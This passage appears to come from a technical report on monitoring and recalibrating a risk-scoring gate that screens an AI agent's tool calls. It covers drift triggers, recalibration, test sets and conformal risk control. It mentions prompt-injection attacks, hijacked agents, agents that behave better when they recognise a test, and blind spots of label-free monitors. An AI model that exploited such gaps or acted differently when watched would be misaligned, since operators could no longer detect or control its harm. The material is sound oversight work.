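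### A change that no label-free monitor can detect

Suppose an agent makes 200 deletions a week in a test database that staff rebuild every night. Each deletion gets a risk score of 0.004, and about one a week is harmful. The company then connects its online shop to this database, which makes it a production system. The agent receives the same tasks and issues the same commands, and the gate still allows every deletion, but about 50 a week now destroy real orders.

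Let x stand for everything the gate records about a call. A label-free monitor calculates some function T(x₁, …, xₙ) of the recorded calls and raises an alarm if the result passes a limit. The recorded calls have the same distribution before and after Monday, so T has the same distribution too, and

P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change)

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate, so the monitor does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. The proof works for any function T, including PSI, the classifier test and model disagreement.

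Without outcomes, a monitor cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs stay the same, and experiments are consistent with this. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a test that changed this relation in ten datasets but left the inputs unchanged. On nine of them, the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the monitor's ability to detect the change stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift level. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports a detection rate of 0% for a similar change.

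The weekly random audit would do much better. It would select about eight of the 200 deletions and find two harmful ones, whereas the scores predict 0.03 harmful deletions in a sample of that size.

The proof also depends on what the gate records. If the gate logged whether each database was a test or production system, the operator could detect Monday's change in deletions by counting the entries of each type. The operator would still need outcomes to learn that a quarter of those deletions were harmful.

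### What an alarm can justify

The operator can't choose a new calibration map from the scores alone, because different causes can produce the same distribution of scores. In week A of the PSI table, the company may have given the agent riskier work without changing the risk at each score. About 138 calls would then be harmful, and the scores would need no correction. Or attackers may be hijacking the agent more often, with the harmful calls looking the same as before. A rise in the rate of harm from 1% to 4% would produce the same distribution, but 400 calls would be harmful, and the right correction would multiply every call's odds of harm by about 4.1.

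The alarm does justify an extra audit. Calls scoring 0.03 carry a 3% risk under the first explanation and an 11% risk under the second, so the gate should escalate them only under the second. If experts audited 100 of these calls, they would find about 3 harmful ones under the first explanation and 11 under the second.

It can also justify escalating the 530 calls in that band until the audit is finished. If reviewers catch the harm, a week of escalation costs about 210 units more than allowing the calls if the first explanation is right, and about 670 less if the second is. If reviewers are as unreliable as Anthropic's paid testers, escalation would cost more than allowing the calls under either explanation, and a second automated check would be a better precaution.

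The absence of an alarm doesn't justify cutting the regular audit, because the newly dangerous deletions would leave all of these signals unchanged.

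## Setting triggers and acting before the update is ready

An alarm is only useful if the operator has already decided how to respond. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires the operator to review, restrict or update the gate. There are four main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | On schedule, whatever has happened | Any change between two dates |
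| Known change, such as a new agent model, prompt or tool | Before the first call | Changes nobody recorded, including new attacks |
| Label-free warning | Within hours or days | New danger in calls that look the same |
| Alarm on audited outcomes | Within days for a large shift, weeks for a small one | Opposite errors that cancel out, and errors in kinds of call the audit rarely includes |

Scheduled checks suit slow drift. When every call's odds of harm doubled in the running example, the outdated threshold wasted about 80 units a week. A check every three months would find the problem after six and a half weeks on average, by which time about 520 units would have been wasted. But if the agent's rate of harm rose from 1% to 9.8%, as in the example of switching from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Neon, the same delay would waste about 15,600 units.

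### Known changes first

Operators usually decide when to install a new agent model, edit a prompt or add a tool, so they can prepare before the first call. An alarm based on outcomes would take about two days to detect the switch to Neon, and during that time the gate would let through about 42 harmful calls a day instead of four.

The simplest preparation is to lower the threshold on the day of the switch, so that the 500 weekly calls scoring 0.03 also go to review. If the new model is no riskier than the old one, reviewing these calls costs about 200 units a week more than allowing them. If the new model is as risky as Neon in the example, reviewing them saves about 2,400 units a week. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if there is at least an 8% chance of such a jump in risk.

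Narayanan and Nagaraj propose automatic checks for known changes. They sort agents into three tiers, mainly by how much damage the agent could do and how little human oversight it has. For the top tier, software queries the model's provider every hour to check which version is running. At every call, it also compares a hash of the agent's prompt (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) with the hash of the approved prompt. The middle tier gets both checks daily and the bottom tier weekly.

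If the prompt's hash doesn't match, the system suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. A new model version also suspends the agent, which must then pass its behavioural tests again. For the top tier, these tests include collecting at least 500 new samples of the agent's reasoning to replace the old baseline. Agents in the top two tiers can't get a waiver.

After a switch like the one to Neon, about two harmful calls would get past the gate in an hour and almost 300 in a week, so the interval between checks matters a great deal. However, the intervals are only suggested defaults. The paper's simulation of 17 agents tested how failures spread between agents and how well a drift index worked, but not the version checks or the suspensions.

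These checks also have gaps. Checking the version number only helps if the provider changes it when the model changes. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* warns that vendors may update models on their own schedule, sometimes without telling customers. A prompt hash wouldn't have changed when the company in the earlier example connected its online shop to a test database, because the prompt stayed the same.

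Operators can reduce the risk of silent changes by choosing a fixed model version where the vendor offers one and by regularly giving the agent the same test tasks. The design in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* mixes a small share of invented cases into ordinary traffic. Software checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones.

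Test tasks that tempt the agent to overstep can reveal a change much faster than an audit. Suppose an agent oversteps on 10% of 400 such tasks. If its odds of overstepping doubled, the count would rise from about 40 to 73, far more than chance would explain. The operator could find out overnight instead of after about three weeks of audits. However, the tasks cover only the dangers someone thought of, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

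No study seems to have measured how much of a gate's miscalibration comes from changes the operator knew about. It is reasonable to put these changes first among the triggers because many of the largest measured shifts followed identifiable changes to a model or prompt, and because the operator can act before any harm occurs. The other triggers are still needed to catch attackers, gradual changes in users' habits and anything missing from the log.

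A label-free warning with no matching entry in the log is a good reason to look for a silent change. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels for their drift index. Above the first, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps working. The agent stops if the index exceeds 1.5 times that level (another default), or if a top-tier warning remains unresolved after two days. Stopping an agent just because a shift is large can be a mistake, since the earlier move to writing documentation produced a large shift but made harm rarer.

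### When a correction pays for itself

Suppose the scores are more spread out than in the earlier tables, and 300 of the 10,000 weekly calls score about 0.035, just below the threshold. If their odds of harm double, their risk rises to 6.8%, and the average loss from allowing each call rises from 0.70 to 1.35 units. That is about 0.35 units more than the loss from escalating it, or about 106 units a week across the 300 calls.

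More generally, the weekly cost of outdated scores is

Σ |pL − c|

where p is a call's true probability of harm and the sum covers only the calls for which the gate makes the wrong choice. An update is worthwhile if

weekly cost × weeks the error would otherwise last > cost of the update

Suppose the labels, testing and staff time for an update cost 800 units. If the update saves 106 units a week, it takes about seven and a half weeks to recover that cost, so it isn't worth doing when the operator plans to replace the agent's model next month. After the switch to Neon, the update would save 2,400 units a week and recover its cost in less than three days.

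In practice the operator doesn't know that the odds have doubled. If experts labelled 300 calls from this group, they would find about 20 harmful ones after a doubling and about 10 or 11 otherwise. Even after a doubling, the estimated weekly cost of the miscalibration would have a standard error of 87 units, almost as large as the estimate. If each label costs at least as much as an ordinary review, the labels would cost at least 300 units, nearly as much as three weeks of miscalibration.

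The operator also has to allow for the chance that the update is unnecessary. If the update doubled the estimated odds when nothing had changed, the gate would send the 300 calls to review and waste 90 units a week, on top of the 800 units spent on the update. With a 90% chance that the doubling is real, the average saving falls to 86 units a week, and the time needed to recover the 800 units rises to about nine weeks.

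Temporarily escalating the 300 calls doesn't require a new calibration curve. It saves 106 units a week if the odds have doubled and wastes 90 if they haven't, so it is worthwhile when the chance that they have doubled is above 46%. The operator can therefore restrict the agent on weaker evidence than updating the score would require. Both calculations assume that reviewers catch the harm.

### A limit tested on COVID-19 patients

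Monitoring and updating worked well together in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of models that predicted whether hospital patients with COVID-19 would survive for 28 days. The researchers fitted three models to data from 7,346 patients admitted to 11 hospitals around New York in March and April 2020, then applied them to 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. The share of patients who died within 28 days fell from 23% in the first group to 10.9% in the second.

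The researchers checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, which they moved forward by 500 patients about every two weeks on average. They measured the integrated calibration index, the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed frequency at that level of risk. They updated the model whenever the index exceeded 0.03. They used each patient's outcome only after the 28 days had passed, because ignoring this delay had made updating look better than it would be in practice.

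Over the whole later period, the main model's index was 0.119 without updates and 0.016 with triggered recalibration. The c statistic barely changed, at 0.758 and 0.755 respectively. Over a wide range of decision thresholds, the unchanged models would have led to worse decisions than treating every patient alike, while the updated ones were generally useful.

The study is good evidence for monitoring and updating, but weaker evidence for a limit of 0.03. The researchers chose the limit and the window size by trying different settings, not by weighing the consequences of wrong decisions. They also tested a logistic regression that updated at every step, regardless of the index. Its index was 0.024, compared with 0.015 for a logistic regression with triggered recalibration. The two versions used different updating methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

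An operator of an agent shouldn't copy the limit. If 1% of calls were harmful, that rate would have to rise above 4% before scores that were uniformly too low produced an average gap of 0.03. The window would also contain only about 20 harmful calls, compared with about 220 deaths at the later death rate.

### Interim measures

An update takes time because the operator has to collect labels, fit the new scores and test them. Meanwhile, the operator can take five measures, listed roughly from least to most disruptive.

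1. **Lower the threshold.** If the odds of harm may have risen by a factor k, the new threshold is t / (t + k(1 − t)), where t is the old one. For a doubling, this lowers 0.05 to 0.026. The change takes effect immediately, but it works only if the score still ranks calls well. The newly dangerous database deletions scored 0.004, so catching them this way would mean escalating 3,000 calls a week.
2. **Audit more.** This prevents no harm directly, but it shows whether the other measures are necessary. Extra audits are most useful among the calls that may have changed.
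3. **Send the affected tools to review.** Reviewing all 200 weekly deletions would cost 200 units. About 50 of them destroy real orders, so reviewers who caught them all would prevent a loss of 1,000.
4. **Withdraw the affected tools.** This makes sense when reviewers can't tell which calls are harmful, or when the damage is irreversible. The operator should then watch for workarounds, such as the direct file edits in the stress test.
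5. **Revert the change.** Going back to the old model, prompt or tool is the only measure that removes the cause. It isn't always possible, because a vendor may have retired the old model, and an operator can't revert a new attack.

This order makes sense when the operator doesn't know what has gone wrong. If trouble starts right after an upgrade and the old version is still available, reverting first may take less work than several weeks of extra reviews. AWS's design both narrows an agent's permissions and reinstalls the last stable version when the agent's safety score falls below a minimum. An operator can also block every tool call with a single policy, typically within seconds.

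### What reviewers can handle

Most of these measures create work for reviewers. The table shows how many calls the gate would escalate each week in the running example.

| Situation | Calls escalated at 0.05 | Correct threshold on the old scores | Calls escalated at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 500 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Every call's odds double | 500 | 0.026 | 1,000 |
| New agent model raises harm to 9.8% | 1,080 | 0.005 | 1,670 |

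Suppose the reviewers can handle 1,000 calls a week, which is just enough to cope with a doubling. After the model change, more calls would get high scores, so the workload would be too high even at the old threshold. At the correct threshold, 670 calls a week would go unreviewed, and after three weeks the backlog would be two weeks' work. If reviewers hurried to keep up, they would probably miss more harmful calls.

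The reviewers should therefore take the riskiest calls first, and the operator needs a rule for the rest. Most of the remaining calls score 0.03, and after the change about 25% of them are harmful. Allowing one does 5 units of harm on average, so blocking these calls is better unless the lost work is worth more than that. Since this would block so many calls, going back to the old model may be better. Expert audits can use up some of the same 1,000 reviews, which is another reason to audit only the calls in question.

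### Lifting restrictions

AWS's design removes permissions quickly and restores them slowly. It combines each agent's accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over its last 50 actions into a score from 0 to 100. The score places the agent in one of four tiers, from read-only access to full autonomy. An agent drops to a lower tier immediately if its safety score falls below the minimum or the system detects planted instructions. To move up, it must keep its overall score above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window.

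The thresholds for moving up and down also differ, so that an agent near a boundary doesn't keep switching tiers. For example, the third tier covers scores from 71 to 90, but an agent needs a score of 76 to enter it.

Requiring much stronger evidence to lift a restriction than to impose one makes sense when a change might be very dangerous. After a change of model, an unnecessary restriction cost 200 units a week, while failing to restrict a much riskier agent cost 2,400. For the 300 calls near the threshold, the same two mistakes cost 90 and 106 units, so there is little reason to require much stronger evidence for lifting a restriction there.

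The post presents its tier boundaries and score weights as a starting template and reports no results from using them. Fifty actions is also a very small sample. If 2% of an agent's actions were harmful, 50 actions would include no harmful ones 36% of the time. People's rejections also affect the score, and a 30% rejection rate caps safety at 70. But a low rejection rate is weak evidence that an agent is safe, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

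### Writing the triggers in advance

Operators of agents could adapt a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for medical devices that use AI. When manufacturers apply to sell a device, they can submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

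The FDA's 2024 edition of the *Marketing Submission Recommendations* had the same three parts. It advises manufacturers to identify any triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift, and to set beforehand the criteria for accepting an update. If an update can't meet the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't introduce the update. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting how far the software may change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* also lists falling performance and fixed weekly or monthly dates as triggers.

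Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original.

However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't allow a manufacturer to replace the model without restriction or put the device to new uses. For a gate, this suggests planning routine recalibration in advance but requiring a separate decision before the agent gets a new kind of work.

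The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they leave the manufacturer to set the numerical limits. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or what limits to use. Its system decides separately whether a proposed update is good enough to introduce and whether the model already in use is at risk. In a test on sepsis prediction, the researchers corrupted a batch of data so badly that the retrained model detected only 43% of sepsis cases. The system rejected the update and raised an alarm about the existing model.

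An operator needs a plan for when the current score looks unsafe and no replacement is ready. The plan should include checking the data, because the corrupted batch also contained false outcomes, which can make a sound model look bad.

Afdideh and colleagues describe their limits as illustrative, but a test gives one of them some support. They set this limit for a drift score at one hospital and checked it on patients from another. With batches of at least 500 patients, it detected every change of hospital and gave no false alarms. However, like other label-free monitors, the score uses only inputs.

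A plan for the running example might look like this:

| Trigger | Immediate action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model, prompt or tool | Run the test tasks before launch, then start with a threshold of 0.026 | Audit 100 calls a week that score about 0.03, and restore the threshold if their estimated risk is below 5% |
| Label-free warning | Look for an unrecorded change and audit 100 of the affected calls | Escalate those calls until the audit is complete, if reviewers have time |
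| Alarm on outcomes | Check the labels, lower the threshold and send affected tools to review | Update if it would pay for itself before the next planned change, and withdraw the tool or revert if no update passes its tests |
| Every three months | Check the log for missing changes and repeat the test tasks | Recalculate the weekly cost of errors |

The plan should also cap the number of calls sent to review, here at 1,000 a week. The 0.026 threshold follows from the running example's costs and an assumed doubling of the odds. The 100 audits and the three-month interval are starting points, and the operator should revise them after seeing in the log how often the agent changes and how far its scores move.

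## Choosing and testing the update

Once an update seems worthwhile, the operator has to decide how much of the score to change. A small change needs data on only a few outcomes but corrects only simple errors, while a larger one can correct more but needs more harmful examples than most audits find.

In the table, s is the log-odds of the old score, p′ is the corrected probability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

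| Update | Formula | What it repairs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | p′ = σ(a + s) | A change in the overall rate of harm | Risk has changed more for some calls than for others |
| Intercept and slope | p′ = σ(a + b·s) | Scores that are also too extreme or too timid | The error isn't a straight line in log-odds |
| Flexible map, such as isotonic regression | p′ = m(s), where m never falls | Any error that depends only on the score | Harms are few, or calls with the same score now carry different risks |
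| Partial revision | p′ = σ(a + b·s + d·x) | A change tied to a known feature x, such as one tool | Nobody has identified the feature |
| Refitting | p′ = σ(f(features)), with f trained again | Changes in many features at once | Harmful examples are too few |

Feng points out in *Updating risk prediction models* that a partial revision works even when the original scorer is a black box, because it uses only the old score and the chosen features.

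### The intercept update

Suppose three weeks of audits in the running example find 24 harmful calls when the scores predicted 12. For low scores, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, which gives a shortcut for the calibration intercept:

a ≈ ln(24/12) = 0.69, with a standard error of about 1/√24 = 0.20

The 95% interval for a runs from 0.29 to 1.09, so the odds of harm have risen by a factor of between about 1.3 and 3.0. (The shortcut gives too small a correction when many harms come from high-scoring calls. With Score A, the full regression would multiply the odds by about 2.3.)

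| Odds multiplied by | Correct threshold on the old scores | Risk of calls scoring 0.03 | Better choice for those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 0.038 | 4.0% | Allow |
| 2 | 0.026 | 5.8% | Escalate |
| 2.98 | 0.017 | 8.4% | Escalate |

The data therefore don't show whether it is better to escalate or allow the 500 weekly calls that score 0.03. Escalating them wastes about 100 units a week if the low end is right, while allowing them wastes about 340 if the high end is right. Making the correction is the better choice, though it could easily be a mistake.

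The estimate will also tend to be too high if it comes from the same weeks that set off the alarm, because an alarm is more likely when the audit happens to find extra harm. Estimating from fresh audits avoids this bias. If every action has the same threshold, adding 0.69 to the log-odds leads to the same decisions as lowering the threshold to 0.026. Correcting the score is more useful when losses, and therefore thresholds, differ between actions.

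*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an intercept update. The model predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, will develop medium or giant aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. Only 2.4% of the children in the training data had such aneurysms, so the researchers resampled the data to raise the share to 49%. This made the predicted risks far too high. Among other children from the same hospital, the ratio of observed to expected cases was 0.054. An intercept update raised the ratio to 1.00 and left the calibration slope at 0.94.

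The researchers fitted the intercept to the same children they used to check it. This always makes the predicted and observed totals match, so the ratio of 1.00 isn't evidence that the correction would work on new patients. With only about 16 cases, the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00. The corrected model still overestimated the highest risks.

At a second hospital, 9.7% of the children had these aneurysms, and the researchers fitted another intercept there. If the two groups had differed only in that rate, the right correction would have multiplied the odds by about 4.5. An operator who moved a gate from a low-risk team to a high-risk one might need a correction of similar size.

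### Slopes, maps and refits

A slope update suits changes that affect high and low scores differently. For example, a new sandbox might make the riskiest shell commands much safer but do little for routine ones, so that the slope b falls below 1. With Score A and three weeks of audits after a doubling of the odds, b would have a standard error of about 0.13. Estimating b adds little uncertainty for calls scoring near 0.03, but the odds for calls scoring 0.001 would be uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, compared with 1.6 for an intercept update. Updating the slope as well as the intercept often helps little. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the study of COVID-19 patients, updating only the intercept did almost as well as updating both.

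Neither method would have helped when the company connected its online shop to a test database. The connection made about 50 of the 200 weekly deletions in that database harmful, raising the week's total of harmful calls from 100 to about 149. An intercept update would have multiplied every call's odds of harm by about 1.6, which wouldn't have changed any decisions. A flexible map would have raised the estimate for all 2,000 calls scoring 0.004 to about 2.9%, still below the threshold, because the 200 deletions share that score with 1,800 safer calls.

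A partial revision would work. The operator sets x to 1 for deletions in that database and 0 for everything else. Raising the deletions' risk from 0.4% to 25% requires a d of about 4.4. Four weeks of ordinary audits would include about 32 of these deletions, eight of them harmful. The 95% interval for their risk would then run from about 13% to 43%, all of it well above the threshold.

Refitting changes each weight separately and can reverse a factor's effect on the score. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* compares three updates of a model for complications after lung surgery. The intercept update lowered every patient's log-odds by 0.65, and the slope update multiplied all the weights by about 1.34. Refitting changed the weight for open-chest surgery from 0.50 to −0.92, so having that surgery now lowered the predicted risk. The c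 statistic rose only from 0.694 to 0.703. If a refitted gate scored deletions as safer than reads, someone should find out why before it went live.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, show how much data refitting needs. Their model used American records to predict death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it after every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. There were about 60 deaths per quarter, or about 480 over two years.

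| Update | Numbers estimated | Brier score, 3 months of data | Brier score, 2 years of data | Slope, 3 months of data | Slope, 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Chosen by statistical tests | Varies | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

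With three months of data, refitting was no better than leaving the model unchanged, and its predictions were far too extreme. Refitting needed two years of data to match the Brier score of an intercept update. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of every update, because hospitals would have had to wait a year to learn who had died.

An audit that finds four harms a week would take 15 weeks to collect 60 and more than two years to collect 480. An operator who has to refit sooner needs harmful examples from other sources, such as test tasks, replays and past incidents. Harm will be far more common in that collection than in deployment, so the operator should then fit an intercept to the random audit.

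Refitting can also go wrong if the old model influenced the outcomes. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. In the simulation, a mortality model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell by 9% to 39% after retraining.

### Picking the simplest adequate update

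*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing among these updates. The test compares each one with the most complex candidate and selects the simplest that isn't significantly worse. In an example from Feng's lecture, shifting the scores is significantly worse than building a new model (p = 0.001), but shifting and scaling them isn't (p = 0.06), so the test would select the update that adjusts both intercept and slope.

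In simulations, the test generally made sensible choices:

| Simulated change | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update, or a modest recalibration |
| Rate of the outcome | Intercept |
| Relation between predictors and outcome | Refit |

The updates the test chose gave calibration at least as good as more complex ones did. But on two models built from VA hospital admissions, small samples led the test to choose simpler updates than later results justified. An operator with 24 harms would have the same problem, because with so little data a poor update may not look significantly worse than a good one.

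Statistical tests can also err in the other direction. Vergouwe and colleagues (2017) proposed an earlier procedure that uses likelihood-ratio tests to check whether an update fits significantly better than the original model. They wanted strong evidence before anyone changed individual weights. Schnellinger and colleagues used this procedure for the last row of their table. With three months of data, it selected a full refit in five of 24 quarters, which probably explains the slope of 0.12.

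A statistically significant improvement can also be tiny. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the same procedure favoured refitting in both datasets. In one of them, updating the intercept and slope cut the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158, while refitting cut it to 0.157.

For a gate with a few dozen audited harms, a sensible default is to update the intercept, add a slope if the calibration curve clearly tilts, and add a term for any tool known to have changed. Updating less often can also work well. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study by Davis's group on kidney injury after a heart procedure. The group combined monitoring with the 2019 test, which led to one refit and two recalibrations in six years. The updated model was better calibrated than both the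 original and one retrained every year.

Needless updates can make scores worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a constant event rate and found that the updated models had calibration intercepts and slopes further from their targets than the model that was not updated.

### Accuracy near the threshold

A straight-line correction can fit the thousands of low-scoring calls well and still be wrong near 0.05, where the gate's decision changes. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, therefore give more weight to cases whose risk is close to the threshold t. They choose a and b to maximise

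Σ wᵢ·[yᵢ·ln(p′ᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ)·ln(1 − p′ᵢ)], with wᵢ = exp(−(oᵢ − t)²/λ)

Here o is a smoothed estimate of the observed rate at that case's old score, and a smaller λ concentrates the weight more. The method is based on the paper's proof that, among all corrections that keep the scores in the same order, those calibrated at the threshold have the greatest net benefit. Net benefit is the number of harmful cases caught minus a penalty for each false alarm.

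Mishra and colleagues tried this method on an American heart-disease score that doctors use with a 7.5% threshold for prescribing statins. In part of a multi-ethnic study population, the method gave a higher estimated net benefit than ordinary recalibration.

The weights are less helpful when harm is rare, because risks of 0.1% and 10% are about equally far from 5%. With λ at 0.01, the smallest value the paper illustrates, calls with risks of 0.1%, 3% and 10% get weights of 0.79, 0.96 and 0.78. A second version of the method, which favours a chosen interval of risks, would suit a gate better. In the running example, an interval from 2% to 15% contains 55 of the 100 weekly harms. Using only the calls in that interval would raise the standard error of the intercept by about a third.

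Before trying any of this, the operator can check whether recalibration is likely to help. Mishra and colleagues suggest plotting the net benefit of every possible cut-off on the old score. If the current cut-off's net benefit is within one standard error of the highest, a new map probably won't improve decisions much.

### When recalibration does harm

These methods correct a score without explaining why it was wrong. *Against reflexive recalibration* argues that this can hurt patients, and gives the example of a cancer-recurrence model built at Hospital A. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The underlying cause is that the two hospitals evaluate tumour samples differently, and the better model depends on the details:

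| Evaluation of tumour samples | Better model | Similar situation for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| A is typical and B is unusual | The original, in most places | A vendor corrects a shared score using labels from one unusually strict customer |
| B is typical and A is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most places | The vendor's original labels came from the unusual customer |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the hospital's own | Two departments authorise different actions |
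| Three approaches are common | One of three versions | A third department has its own rules |
| A is typical and B is about to switch to its approach | The original, even at B | A burst of attacks is about to end |

Simply adopting the recalibrated model would probably do harm in the first and last cases and fall short of the best results in the third and fourth.

The last case is the most relevant to a single operator. Suppose attackers plant instructions in the documentation of a popular software library, and the agent's odds of harm double for three weeks. The operator detects the change through audits and adds 0.69 to every score's log-odds, just as the library's maintainers remove the instructions. The gate then sends the 500 weekly calls scoring 0.03 to review unnecessarily, at a net loss of about 200 units a week. A test for scores that are too high would take about four weeks to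 raise an alarm, and the update would lose about 800 units in that time. The operator could instead have escalated only the calls made after the agent read that documentation, and set an end date for the restriction.

The article does not oppose recalibration in general, and it concedes that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may not be available. An operator who is losing 2,400 units a week after a change of agent model shouldn't wait for a full explanation. The most important question is whether the cause will last, and the operator may be able to tell quickly from the log of changes. Recalibration is justified if the change is permanent, and a temporary restriction is appropriate if it isn't. If the cause is unknown, the operator can recalibrate and set a date to check whether the correction is still needed.

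### A new prompt needs a new map

A calibration map works only for the raw score it was fitted to. If the operator edits the gate model's prompt, the same raw score can correspond to a different probability of harm. In the earlier audit of a gate with four risk levels, 2 of 1,000 "low" actions and 12 of 200 "medium" ones were harmful. Suppose a stricter prompt moves 300 of the low actions up to medium. If those 300 are as safe as the other low actions, the rate of harm at medium falls to about 2.5%. The old map still gives medium actions a probability of 5.3%, so the gate escalates all 500 when it should allow them.

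Fixing this takes little work because the labels describe the actions, not the model's verdicts. If the log contains everything the model originally saw, the operator can run the labelled actions through the new prompt and fit a new map without any more audits. As with the first fit, the operator should leave out actions that guided the rewrite of the prompt. The operator has to do the same for a new version of the model. If the edited prompt belongs to a model judge that labels outcomes, the operator also has to measure the judge's error rates again.

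### Testing before release

Before an update goes live, the operator should compare the old and new gates on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of labelled actions that nobody uses for fitting. The set needs plenty of harmless actions as well as harmful ones. If the operator uses it to check calibration, its actions should come from later weeks than the fitting data.

Apollo Research's retest of auto mode shows why the gate's developers shouldn't see the test cases. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined, so some of the drop could have come from fitting the classifier to the attacks Anthropic had studied.

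The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, then out of 1,000 attacks the new classifier would catch 60 more and miss 18 that the old one had caught, for a miss rate of about 8%. So the classifier improved, but an operator would want to check whether the new misses all involved one tool. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected harmless actions, and a stricter classifier may block more of them.

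A small test set can't reliably show which classifier is better. With 100 attacks, the same rates would mean that the updated classifier catches about six attacks the old one missed and misses about two the old one caught. If the two classifiers were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

Tanner and colleagues (2024), who studied updating for a cystic fibrosis model, distinguish between testing candidate updates proactively and testing them only in response to a problem. With either approach, the old and new versions of a gate can run side by side, with both scoring live actions but only the old one making decisions. Experts then need to label only the actions on which the two disagree. For the intercept update, those are the 500 weekly calls scoring 0.03, and the new gate is better if more than 5% of them are harmful. If the true risk is 5.8%, 300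 labels would give an interval of about 3% to 8%. That range includes 5%, so the comparison would reveal a serious mistake but couldn't confirm a small gain.

Running the gates side by side also doesn't show how the agent will respond to the new gate's blocks, and in Ray's experiments some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. The next step is to let the new gate decide for a small, random share of tasks. Each task should use the same gate throughout, or an agent could retry a blocked action until the more lenient gate handled it.

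The operator should also prepare to roll back the update. The model version, prompt, calibration map and threshold should be stored and restored together, because nobody has tested an old map on new raw scores. The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of wrongly blocked actions. If the update was a response to a riskier agent, a rollback restores a gate that was already letting too much through, so the operator should also lower the threshold or return to the old agent.

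## Controlling the threshold directly under drift

Recalibration corrects the probabilities, and the ratio of costs then sets the threshold. An operator can instead set the threshold directly, which only requires the score to rank cases well. With labelled data, the operator can measure how much harm each possible threshold would have let through and choose the highest one that keeps this harm below a limit.

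### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, turn this idea into a guarantee. The operator takes n past cases with outcome labels, sets a target α, and picks the highest threshold for which

(1 + past cases that were both accepted and harmful) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 agent runs and a target of 8%, the numerator can be at most 40.08, so at most 39 runs may be both accepted and harmful.

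The extra 1 counts the next run as if it will be accepted and harmful. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 500 old runs and the new one is equally likely. Each of the 501 runs is then equally likely to be the new one. If at most 8% of them are accepted and harmful, the chance that the new run is accepted and harmful is at most 8%.

This guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, unlike the guarantee of CASEL's threshold rule. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with 500 cases and a 10% target, the true error rate exceeds the target for 48% of samples.

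In the running example, a threshold of 0.05 lets through 30 harmful calls in 10,000, or 0.3%. If every call's odds of harm double, the same threshold lets through 0.59%. Conformal risk control's guarantee doesn't cover this, because the new calls are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. When the agent changes, the method needs fresh labels or some further assumption.

### ToolChain-CRC

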